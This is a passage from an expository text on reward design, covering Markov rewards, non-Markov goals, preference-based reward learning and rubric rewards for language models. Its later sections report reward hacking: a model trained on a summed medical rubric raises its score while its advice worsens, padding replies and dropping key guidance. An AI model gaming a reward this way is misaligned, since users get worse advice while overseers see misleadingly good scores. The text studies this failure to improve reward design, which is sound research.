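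Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the axioms of expected utility exactly when a Markov reward and a discount that each depend only on the current step represent them. They also provide a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The result covers tasks with a constant discount, tasks with no discount, and tasks that end, with γ equal to 0 at the end. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a similar formula based on expected utility and the requirement that today's preferences between plans for tomorrow match tomorrow's.

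In this theorem, the discount can vary with what the agent does. The hiker therefore satisfies the axiom, with a γ of 1 for the smooth path and ½ for the rough one, even though the two parts of the walk interact. This makes the theorem's claim broader than the claim that value is a sum of separate scores for each step. Value is additive in that sense only if the discount doesn't depend on what happened, though it can depend on how much time has passed.

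### Why the multiplier must be 1

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity axiom excludes the hiker because it requires that the past not affect the strength of a preference either. We can measure strength by setting one preference against another in a gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the hiker goes for the walk or stays home for lunch. A plain lunch is worth 2 and a good one 5. Before the toss, the hiker can choose the better walk and the plain lunch as the two possible outcomes, or the worse walk and the good lunch.

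| Way to the junction | Viewpoint on heads, plain lunch on tails | Café on heads, good lunch on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth path | (6 + 2)/2 = 4 | (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 |
| Rough path | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 | (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 |

The ranking of the two gambles depends on the path, and the axiom rules this out.

The proof that m must be 1 takes only a few lines:

1. An even chance of a walk or nothing is as good as an even chance of nothing or a walk.
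2. By additivity, we can put the same earlier step in front of the heads outcome on both sides. So an even chance of "the step, then the walk" or nothing is as good as an even chance of the step alone or the walk alone.
3. The utility of the step followed by the walk is therefore the utility of the step plus the utility of the walk.

This is Harsanyi's argument about Ann and Bob, applied to two steps instead of two people.

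Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that the axiom is hard to interpret. They suggest checking one of its consequences, that when parts of a trajectory are fixed, the agent can ignore them while optimising the rest. Failing this check rules out additivity, but preferences can pass it without being additive. The hiker's preferences pass, since the smooth path is better whatever comes next and visiting the viewpoint is better whatever came before, but they aren't additive because the two choices interact.

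A constant discount of 0.9 also violates the axiom, since it makes the multiplier 0.9. But we can treat the discount as a 10% chance after each step that everything ends, perhaps because the robot breaks down. An ordinary sum of rewards then gives the same expected value.

Path-obliviousness is stronger still. It says that only the first and last states matter, which is reasonable for chess but not for figure skating.

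### One cake, two bakeries

Some goals have no Markov reward. For example, a household robot passes one bakery in the morning and another in the afternoon. Its owner wants exactly one cake, so a day with one cake is worth 1, and a day with none or two is worth 0. The robot's state records which bakery it is at, but not what it has already bought.

| Purchases | Value to the owner | Return if each purchase earns 1 | Return with one remembered fact |
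|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Morning only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Afternoon only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

If each purchase earns a reward of 1, buying both cakes gives the highest total. No other pair of rewards fixes this, because buying a cake in the afternoon is an improvement if none was bought in the morning but a mistake otherwise, and adding rewards can't produce that reversal. A positive multiplier doesn't help either, since it can weaken a preference but can't reverse it.

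We could still get the robot to buy exactly one cake by giving it a reward of 1 for a morning purchase and −1 for an afternoon purchase. This works until the morning bakery sells out. The robot should then buy a cake in the afternoon, but the −1 gives it an incentive not to.

The last column shows a proper fix, which adds to the state whether the robot has already bought a cake. Buying a cake earns 1 if it hasn't and −1 if it has. The reward is Markov again because it depends only on the current state and action, and the returns match the owner's values in all four cases.

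### A reward for every history

The same repair works for any utility u over histories. Let h be the history so far and t the next step, and set the reward to the change in utility, as AETDICE did with the taxi's totals:

r(t; h) = u(h then t) − u(h).

Over three steps, the rewards are u₁ − u₀, u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂, where u₀ is the utility at the start and u₃ the utility at the end. They add up to u₃ − u₀ because the intermediate terms cancel. Bowling and colleagues observe that, if rewards can depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis therefore holds trivially for anyone who satisfies the expected utility axioms.

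This applies redescription to time. It splits "buying a cake" into two acts, buying a first cake and buying a second. Like Brown's values for denials, it can fit whatever values the wholes have.

We can't learn much about what the owner values from the rewards for single steps, because the owner's preferences between complete days don't determine how good it is to have one cake at noon. We could give the robot a reward of 1 for the first cake and −1 for the second, or nothing until the evening and then 1 if there is exactly one cake in the house. Both methods give every day the right total, so the −1 doesn't measure how bad a second cake is in itself.

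A philosopher can describe situations as finely as an argument needs, but a finer description gives an agent more to store and more states in which it must learn what to do.

### What memory costs

Each yes-or-no fact an agent remembers can double the number of states, so k facts can multiply it by 2^k. A robot that moves between 100 locations has 100 states if only its location matters. If it also remembers ten such facts, it can have 102,400 states, and with twenty it can have more than 100 million. If it remembers everything, and each step has ten possible combinations of situation and action, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps. Bowling and colleagues warn that a limited agent, or a limited person supervising it, may be unable to calculate a reward that requires complete memory.

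But the robot often needs fewer than 2^k records. Suppose it passes ten bakeries and its owner still wants one cake. There are 1,024 possible records of which bakeries it has bought from, but it only needs to know whether it has no cake, one cake or more than one. Haskell's method merges histories when the differences between them never affect later preferences, so it would reduce the 1,024 records to these three.

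Researchers call a reward that comes with a small memory of this kind a *reward machine*. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can rank policies in ways that Markov rewards cannot. Another option is to state the goal in temporal logic, using rules such as "eventually buy a cake". But the same paper notes that when neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, a temporal-logic rule can only sort policies into those that pass and those that fail, so it can't rank three policies from best to worst.

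Memory can also matter when the owner dislikes risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. Suppose the owner ranks policies by their average total minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first payment always gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first payment. Bowling and colleagues suggest adding that payment to the state. A reward can then favour the right behaviour in this example, but the owner's ranking of all gambles still doesn't fit expected utility, because a variance penalty violates independence.

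### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. Alice might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

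One of their examples has the same structure as the two bakeries. There are two states and two actions, and Bob must take each action in exactly one state. In another, Bob must keep moving in one direction of his choice on a grid, but the state records only his position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why Markov rewards cannot express these tasks. A Markov reward makes one or more actions best in each state, and any policy that always picks one of the best actions is optimal. If "always go north" and "always go east" are both optimal, then so is going north on some squares and east on others. Similarly, no Markov reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because always playing rock would score just as well.

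Some tasks become possible if the acceptable policies only need higher returns than the unacceptable ones, and don't need the same return as each other. Suppose the owner will accept no cake or one cake, but not two. If buying no cake, buying only a morning cake and buying only an afternoon cake all have to give the same return, then each purchase adds nothing, and buying both gives that return too. But if each purchase has a reward of −1, the three acceptable days have returns of 0, −1 and −1, and the unacceptable one has a return of −2. The task of buying exactly one cake is impossible by either standard.

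To see how common tasks with no Markov reward are, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. The share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less similar to one another. Because the tasks were random, the experiment doesn't show how often a real designer would run into the problem.

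Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it requires each one to score higher than every unacceptable policy that differs from it in a single state, then checks whether any reward meets all these requirements. It can therefore show that the assumed form is wrong, which Shi and Knox's questions about car journeys cannot. But Alice must know the environment exactly. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both.

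Whether such results refute Sutton's hypothesis depends on what we count as a goal. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples requires a particular action in a state that Bob never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't accept this as a goal, since the requirement makes no difference to what happens. They agree that the two-action example is a failure of Markov reward, and show that it violates temporal indifference.

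At the other extreme, suppose the goal is to follow a particular policy that picks one action in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that Sutton is then right, because we can reward the agent with +1 when it takes the prescribed action and −1 when it doesn't. But a designer who can write this reward already knows what the agent should do in every state.

### Objectives with different discount rates

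History can matter even when each of an agent's objectives has a Markov reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that values both work and play. A day of play earns a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9 because its benefits come later. The agent adds the two discounted returns.

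| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent does the same calculation tomorrow, it gets the same answer and plays again. It keeps putting off work and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that the preferences for each objective, and the combined preferences, follow expected utility theory and are consistent over time. He also assumes that two options rank equally in the combination whenever they rank equally under every objective, so by Harsanyi's theorem the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values. When two plans start tomorrow, the difference between their values is multiplied by 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work to get the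 difference today. If the plans are equally good for work, the combined difference must be multiplied by 0.5, and if they are equally good for play, it must be multiplied by 0.9, so no single discount factor fits both cases. The combination therefore has a Markov reward only if the objectives have the same discount factor.

The value of a plan today is still additive over time, because it is a sum of one score per day. A day of play after t days scores 0.5 × 0.5^t, and a day of work scores 0.3 × 0.9^t. But no fixed daily reward with a single discount factor can produce these scores, because the value of work relative to play depends on the date.

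Pitis repairs this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. The weights start at 1, and after one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing for another day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent now starts work as planned. This adds only one number per objective to the state, far less than a complete history. In this example the number depends only on the date, but it can also depend on what the agent has done, because different actions can have different discount factors.

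The repair also means that the first day's preferences govern the agent for ever. Pitis finds this hard to defend if the days stand for generations, since people shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences. He proposes a compromise that gradually reduces the influence of earlier preferences. In a version of the example where the agent comes to value an occasional day of play, under one setting the agent plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for the best possible plan. However, the compromise means that the agent no longer sticks exactly to its original plan.

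The same conflict could arise for a household robot that serves two people, since they may not be equally patient.

### Why keep Markov rewards?

The best argument for Markov rewards is that they make planning much easier. Suppose a robot moves around a grid of 100 squares, with four possible moves at each of 20 steps. There are more than a trillion sequences of moves. But if the rewards are Markov, we can work backwards, first finding the best last move from each square, then using those results to find the best move with two steps left, and so on. This method, called *dynamic programming*, evaluates only 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 moves. It works because nothing the robot did earlier can change which remaining moves are best from its current square.

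Adding a remembered fact leaves the method unchanged but can double the work, to 16,000 moves. With ten facts, there may be about 8 million moves. So adding one well-chosen fact is practical, but we can't add facts indefinitely.

Learning benefits in a similar way. A robot that discovers a good route from one square can use it however it reached that square. If the state also includes ten remembered facts, the robot may have to relearn the route for each combination of them, unless it can generalise from one to another. Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn a reward over whole histories. They also think it natural to score a situation's immediate worth, such as the cost of buying a solar panel.

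Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare ways of specifying goals by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. Several, including temporal logic and the long-run average reward, can express more than Markov rewards and still allow dynamic programming. But Abel and Ho say that average rewards are harder to compute than discounted ones, and that researchers have arguably chosen their rules for combining rewards to keep the computation simple. A designer who also wants simple computation can start with a Markov reward and add only the facts about the past that change what the agent should do next, such as whether there is already a cake in the house.

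## Reward models learned from comparing clips

A designer who wants a robot to buy exactly one cake can work out what the robot needs to remember, but goals such as doing a backflip or driving considerately are harder to write down. Developers often learn rewards for these goals by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which they prefer. People judge whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step, so the standard method assumes that people add up the rewards of the steps they see.

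### From clips to steps

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this assumption to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. A neural network gives every step a reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first clip follows the same formula as in the Moral Machine model:

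P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

Suppose the steps in one clip have rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the steps in the other have 0, 1 and 0. The totals are 2 and 1, so the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. If a person chooses the second, training lowers the rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second. Christiano and colleagues compare the totals to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

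Because a clip's predicted reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, a single comparison can train the reward for every step in both clips. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900, which took less than an hour to collect, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Getting the same result with single frames would have required many more comparisons.

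In return, the model assumes that the same steps are worth the same in any order and in any company. It also has somewhere to put choices that no sum can explain, because Christiano and colleagues allow a 10% chance that a person answers at random. (The predicted probability therefore never goes above 95%.)

### Many rewards fit the same choices

Even if people add up rewards, their choices may not reveal the individual rewards. Suppose that in every clip where a robot picks up a cup, it then puts the cup on a shelf, and that people's choices imply a total reward of 2 for the two steps. Those choices may not show how much of the total comes from each step.

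| Picking up the cup | Shelving it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 |

All three rows predict the same choices, but a robot trained on the last row will pick up the cup and never put it down. Comparisons that include clips of the robot continuing to hold the cup would distinguish the last row from the other two.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by penalising rewards that are large or change quickly from step to step. The penalty is the average squared reward plus the average squared change. The three rows have penalties of 1, 6 and 21, so the method favours an even split. This rules out the worst case, but the method would do the same even if people cared only about getting the cup onto the shelf.

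A similar choice arises when developers use comparisons to repair a reward that a designer wrote by hand. If the reward ranks two trajectories the wrong way round, they can raise the better one's score or lower the worse one's, and the comparisons don't favour either repair. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, prefer to lower the worse one's score because they expect most faulty rewards to be too generous.

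Comparisons between equally long clips also can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches a goal. If we add 2 to every step's reward, both clips in any comparison gain the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But each step now gives a reward of 1, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments. It disappears if every episode has the same length, which may partly explain why researchers often fix the length.

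Knox and colleagues also show that perfectly consistent answers can contain too little information to identify the reward. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher total will rank a win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above a loss, whether a win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth taking only if a win is worth more than 10. Like the product and its logarithm in the first section, the two rewards give the same ranking of outcomes that are certain but different rankings of a gamble. Under the summed-reward model, the answers can distinguish the two rewards only if people sometimes choose the worse clip, and do so more often when the totals are close.

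### What comes after the clip

Adding up the rewards in a clip can misrepresent a person's judgment because the sum leaves out what happens after the clip, or because steps within the clip interact. Researchers have made more progress on the first problem.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V be the highest return an agent can get from a given situation. If chance plays no part, then

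regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)].

The table compares two clips from a task in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. Both clips start five steps from the goal and last two steps.

| Clip | Rewards | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Moves away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

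The two clips have the same total reward, so the original model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. If we use the difference in regret instead, the same formula predicts that 98% of people will choose the clip that ends near the goal.

To see which model fits real choices better, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move also cost a dollar or two, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

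Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made, so neither model predicted individual choices well. The better evidence for regret is that when two pairs of clips had the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

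Regret's advantage mattered most when data were scarce. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, but with 90 or fewer, regret did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those clips it led to worse driving than moving at random. On the other hand, the participants had learned exactly what the van was trying to achieve, which probably made them think about where it would go next. People who compare clips of an unfamiliar robot may not look so far ahead.

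Regret is a sum over steps, because each move away from the goal adds 2 and each move towards it adds nothing, regardless of the other moves. The experiment is therefore evidence that people consider what would happen after a clip ends, not that steps within the clip interact.

If people choose by regret but a developer fits a model that assumes they choose by summed reward, the fitted numbers measure how good each action is compared with the best available action. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. In the example above, the "reward" would be 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, up to a constant. These numbers will guide the agent well enough while the map stays the same and the constant causes no trouble, but they may lead it the wrong way if someone blocks the road.

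Summed reward remains popular despite its poorer fit. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that it is simpler to learn. Calculating regret requires the best achievable return from each situation, which changes every time training updates the reward.

### Separating goals from beliefs

People can judge a clip by its regret only if they know what the best behaviour would be. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) drops this requirement. It scores a clip by the sum of its rewards plus the value the person expects to follow, though that expectation may be mistaken.

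In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, and clip B shows it taking two steps right. The person might think that the left side is a dead end, or that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Suppose reaching the treasure adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The robot starts four steps to the left of the treasure. If it can reappear on the right, clip A leaves it one step away.

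| Person's belief | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| The grid wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| The left side is a dead end | −1 + 5 = 4 | −2 + 8 = 6 |

The person wants the same thing in both rows but prefers a different clip in each. Suppose the person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around and chooses A. An agent that knows the map and interprets the choice as a judgment of regret will conclude that the person likes something on the left. With Marklund and Van Roy's model, the agent can instead explain the choice by the high value the person expects at the left edge, without changing its estimate of the reward.

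This separation provably works in general under two assumptions. The first is that a sum of rewards represents the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They must also imagine that the starting point makes no difference in the very long run. Any reward and end value that fit all the person's choices between clips then give a reward that ranks complete futures correctly. Because the first assumption already includes additivity over time, the theorem doesn't apply to someone whose goal depends on how steps combine.

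Marklund and Van Roy also cite Christiano and colleagues' finding that learned rewards can anticipate later rewards, and take it to suggest that people look ahead. The finding is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it came from training with 1,400 comparisons, and in the simulated robot tasks only a program answered that many. The program ranked clips strictly by the rewards inside them. The learned rewards probably anticipated later ones because steps that lead to a reward often share a clip with it, as with the robot and its cup.

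People's expectations also depend on how competent they think the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who prefers it may be training a car that will drive off the cliff. In a study, changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The paper's simulations suggest that raters often do harm by assuming the agent will behave optimally.

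In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) ask less of raters, who need only guess how the agent they are watching would continue. The method scores a clip by its discounted rewards plus an estimate of what the agent would earn from the last step onwards. Several raters compare the same two clips, and the method inverts the choice formula to infer the difference in score from the share who prefer each clip. If 73% prefer the first clip, its score is about 1 higher than the second's. The method uses these differences to adjust the agent's behaviour directly, without a reward model.

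SP3O beat three other methods in most of the tests on simulated robots and a language model, and its lead grew as tasks got longer. The methods differ in more than how they score clips, so we can't attribute the improvement to the end value alone. Clips that were too short or too long gave worse results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid the omission by having people compare whole trajectories, but that is impractical when a trajectory is hours of driving.

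### Interactions within a clip

An end value doesn't help if the problem lies inside the clip. In one task used in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022), an agent must collect a key before entering a treasure zone. Suppose entering with the key is worth 1.

| | Enters the treasure zone | Stays outside |
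|---|---|---|
| Collected the key | 1 | 0 |
| No key | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is 1. If the agent's state records only its position, a clip with the key and a clip without it can end in the same state, so both would have the same end value.

Early and colleagues still add up rewards across steps, but let each step's reward depend on a small learned memory of earlier steps. This is like adding whether the robot has already bought a cake to its state, except that the model has to learn what to store. It learns from one score for each whole trajectory, with no information about which steps earned it. The memory then becomes part of the agent's state, so its actions can depend on whether it has the key. In tests, agents trained this way matched or outperformed agents that had the true memory and rewards.

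The scores in those tests came from a program that used memory, so the experiments show that the method can find an interaction but not that people's judgments contain one. The researchers also knew in advance that two numbers would be enough memory for every task, which nobody would know with human raters.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, fitted a more flexible model to human choices. It scores a clip as

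w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each reward r can depend on everything up to that step, and each weight w can depend on the whole clip. This is a sum in form only, since changing one step can change every weight. The table shows average scores on three groups of simulated tasks.

| Task | Plain sum | Memory, equal weights | Memory and weights | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
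| Hopping and walking | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

The gain was large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. The weights rose sharply at important moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. With the model and 300 comparisons, a one-legged robot also learned to do a double backflip, which an agent trained with the plain sum failed to learn. A reward based only on the present moment can't distinguish the first rotation from the second.

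These results don't prove that the raters' judgments were non-additive. The new model also did well when a program chose clips by their summed reward, so some of its advantage may come from producing rewards that are easier to learn from. But the plain sum did noticeably worse with human raters than with the program, which suggests that people were responding to something the sum left out. The researchers supplied the human judgments themselves, and we don't know whether ordinary raters would give the same results.

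The weights also play no part in training the agent, because they depend on how the clip ends and the agent needs its reward before then. Kim and colleagues use only the r's, which the agent adds up with a standard discount. So even if people do give more weight to a dramatic moment, the agent does not maximise the weighted score that predicted their choices.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) models how the quality of a robot arm's behaviour changes before a person stops and corrects it, using 876 corrections from 120 participants. In one model, the behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in. In another, inspired by the peak–end rule, it improves to a peak and then gets worse.

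The simpler model predicted the time of the correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 for the peak model, and was also better at inferring the person's goal. Shuffling the values of earlier moments made the forecasts worse for five of the six models tested, so the order of events helps to predict when someone will step in. But the peak–end rule describes how people judge an episode afterwards, which is different from deciding to stop a robot. The peak model also relied on estimates of where each peak was, which could add errors to its predictions.

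### Whole replies and conversations

For chat models, people usually compare complete replies, and the reward model gives each reply a single score. Knox and colleagues describe a reply as a clip with only one step. With one step there is nothing to sum, so the model doesn't need to assume that the parts of a reply don't interact. For example, a reply can score lower because its last paragraph contradicts a correct first paragraph.

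The regret and summed-reward models also make the same predictions if the conversation ends with the reply. Suppose the best possible reply scores 10, and the two replies being compared score 7 and 4. Their regrets are 3 and 6, so the gap is 3 under both models, and both predict that people will choose the better reply 95% of the time. This explains why, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes, either model can justify the main method of training chat models from human preferences.

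The total reward is again a sum if a developer scores reasoning steps separately or adds up the scores of replies over a conversation. A reward model that reads the conversation so far can take earlier turns into account, but its score for a reply may still omit what that reply leads to. For example, a clarifying question looks less helpful than an immediate answer if the rater doesn't consider the better answer the question makes possible. Comparisons between single replies also don't show how much to discount later turns.

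The undetected constant becomes a problem again because conversations vary in length. Suppose a complete answer scores 5 and ends the conversation, while two partial answers score 3 each. The partial answers win by 6 to 5. If we subtract 2 from every score, the reward model predicts the same choices between replies, but the complete answer now wins by 3 to 2. Whether the chat model learns to drag out conversations can therefore depend on a number that the raters' choices don't determine. Averaging the scores would remove this problem, but it has the same drawback as average utilitarianism, because a useful extra turn would lower the score of a conversation whose other turns were better.

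*Alignment in Time* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) scores conversations by their best turn and their last two turns instead. Its system detects when an exchange is going badly and uses more computation on the worst moments and the ending, without training a reward model. In eight-turn tests with small language models, it raised the average quality score by 0.08 over a simpler peak–end method. But the score was the paper's own and gives extra weight to peaks and endings, so the result doesn't show whether users judge conversations that way. Finding out would require asking users to compare whole conversations.

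## Partial credit for language models

A single score for a complete reply gives a language model little to learn from. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, all the attempts get the same score. Developers therefore often give partial credit by scoring each reasoning step or requirement separately and adding up the points. A sum that is only roughly right may be good enough for comparing ordinary replies. It is riskier as a training reward, because training keeps shifting the replies toward whatever earns more points.

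### How points make up for each other

Suppose a marker scores medical answers on eleven criteria. The critical one, telling the patient to go to hospital, is worth 10 points. The other ten, such as a reminder to drink water, are worth 2 points each. An answer that misses the critical criterion but meets all the others earns 20 points, while one that meets the critical criterion and two others earns 14. A sum always lets success on some parts make up for failure on another, which is called *compensation*.

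If the critical criterion were worth more than 20 points, no number of reminders could make up for missing it. But adjusting the weights doesn't work when two criteria matter only in combination. For example, naming the right drug is no use if the dose is dangerous.

Giving the critical criterion more weight may also do little to change what the model learns. A reply's expected score is the sum of each criterion's points multiplied by the probability of meeting it. Suppose there are ten minor criteria worth 2 points each and one critical criterion worth 10. Suppose also that the same amount of training could raise the model's chance of meeting each minor criterion from 50% to 100%, or its chance of meeting the critical one from 30% to 50%. Improving on the minor criteria would add 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 10 points to the expected score, while improving on the critical one would add 10 × 0.2 = 2. Even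 if the critical criterion were worth 25 points, the same improvement would add only 5.

### Rubrics as rewards

A *rubric* is a checklist of criteria for judging a reply. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a language model to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science. A second language model, the judge, then checked each reply against the criteria. One version of their reward is a weighted sum:

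r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the criterion's weight, which is 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Meeting four optional criteria therefore counts for more than meeting one essential criterion.

In another version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the reply a single rating from 1 to 10. This version got the best results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle", but most later work still uses them. The single rating doesn't require the criteria to be independent, but it hides how the judge combined them.

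### Higher scores, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how training on such a sum can affect medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, for 300 steps. At each step the model wrote eight replies to each question, and training made the replies with above-average rewards more likely. They then scored the model in two ways on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations. *Coverage*, the score most published work reports, uses detailed criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* uses criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether a reply makes an emergency referral clear.

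Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the fall came early, with a drop of about 20 points in the first 50 steps. Training also made the model's replies about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that a long answer should not distract the user from seeking care.

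A language model assigned both scores, so the results could reflect its errors. But two judge models that compared replies without seeing any rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a stable preference. The main judge agreed with individual doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the judge came from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell by less (8 points) and coverage rose by more (18 points), so a developer who relied on that judge would have had a much more favorable view of the training.

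The researchers also saw the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in the summed reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

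Deleting the key advice changed the score no more than rephrasing the answer did. A model could therefore drop the advice, mention one more disease, and get a higher score.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause, the researchers repeated the training with different changes.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
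| Sum, with shorter replies | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a mild penalty for departing from the original model | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty for departing from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |

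Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness, since cutting replies by 42% barely helped. The strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much. Raising the weights of critical criteria didn't improve appropriateness.

The last two rows keep every criterion word for word and change only the *aggregation*, the rule that combines the verdicts. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using a single rating recovered slightly more. Coverage also rose. This is good evidence that adding the criteria separately caused part of the loss. The pattern was similar in a model twice the size.

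The researchers also trained the model to imitate a set of example replies, each chosen as the best of six by its rubric score. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, with coverage about as high as that of the best reward-trained model. Selecting replies this way evidently did no such harm. It is a much weaker form of optimisation than hundreds of steps of training, although the example replies may simply have been good to begin with. However, imitation lowered accuracy on a test of medical exam questions by 5.7 points.

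### Criteria that must hold together

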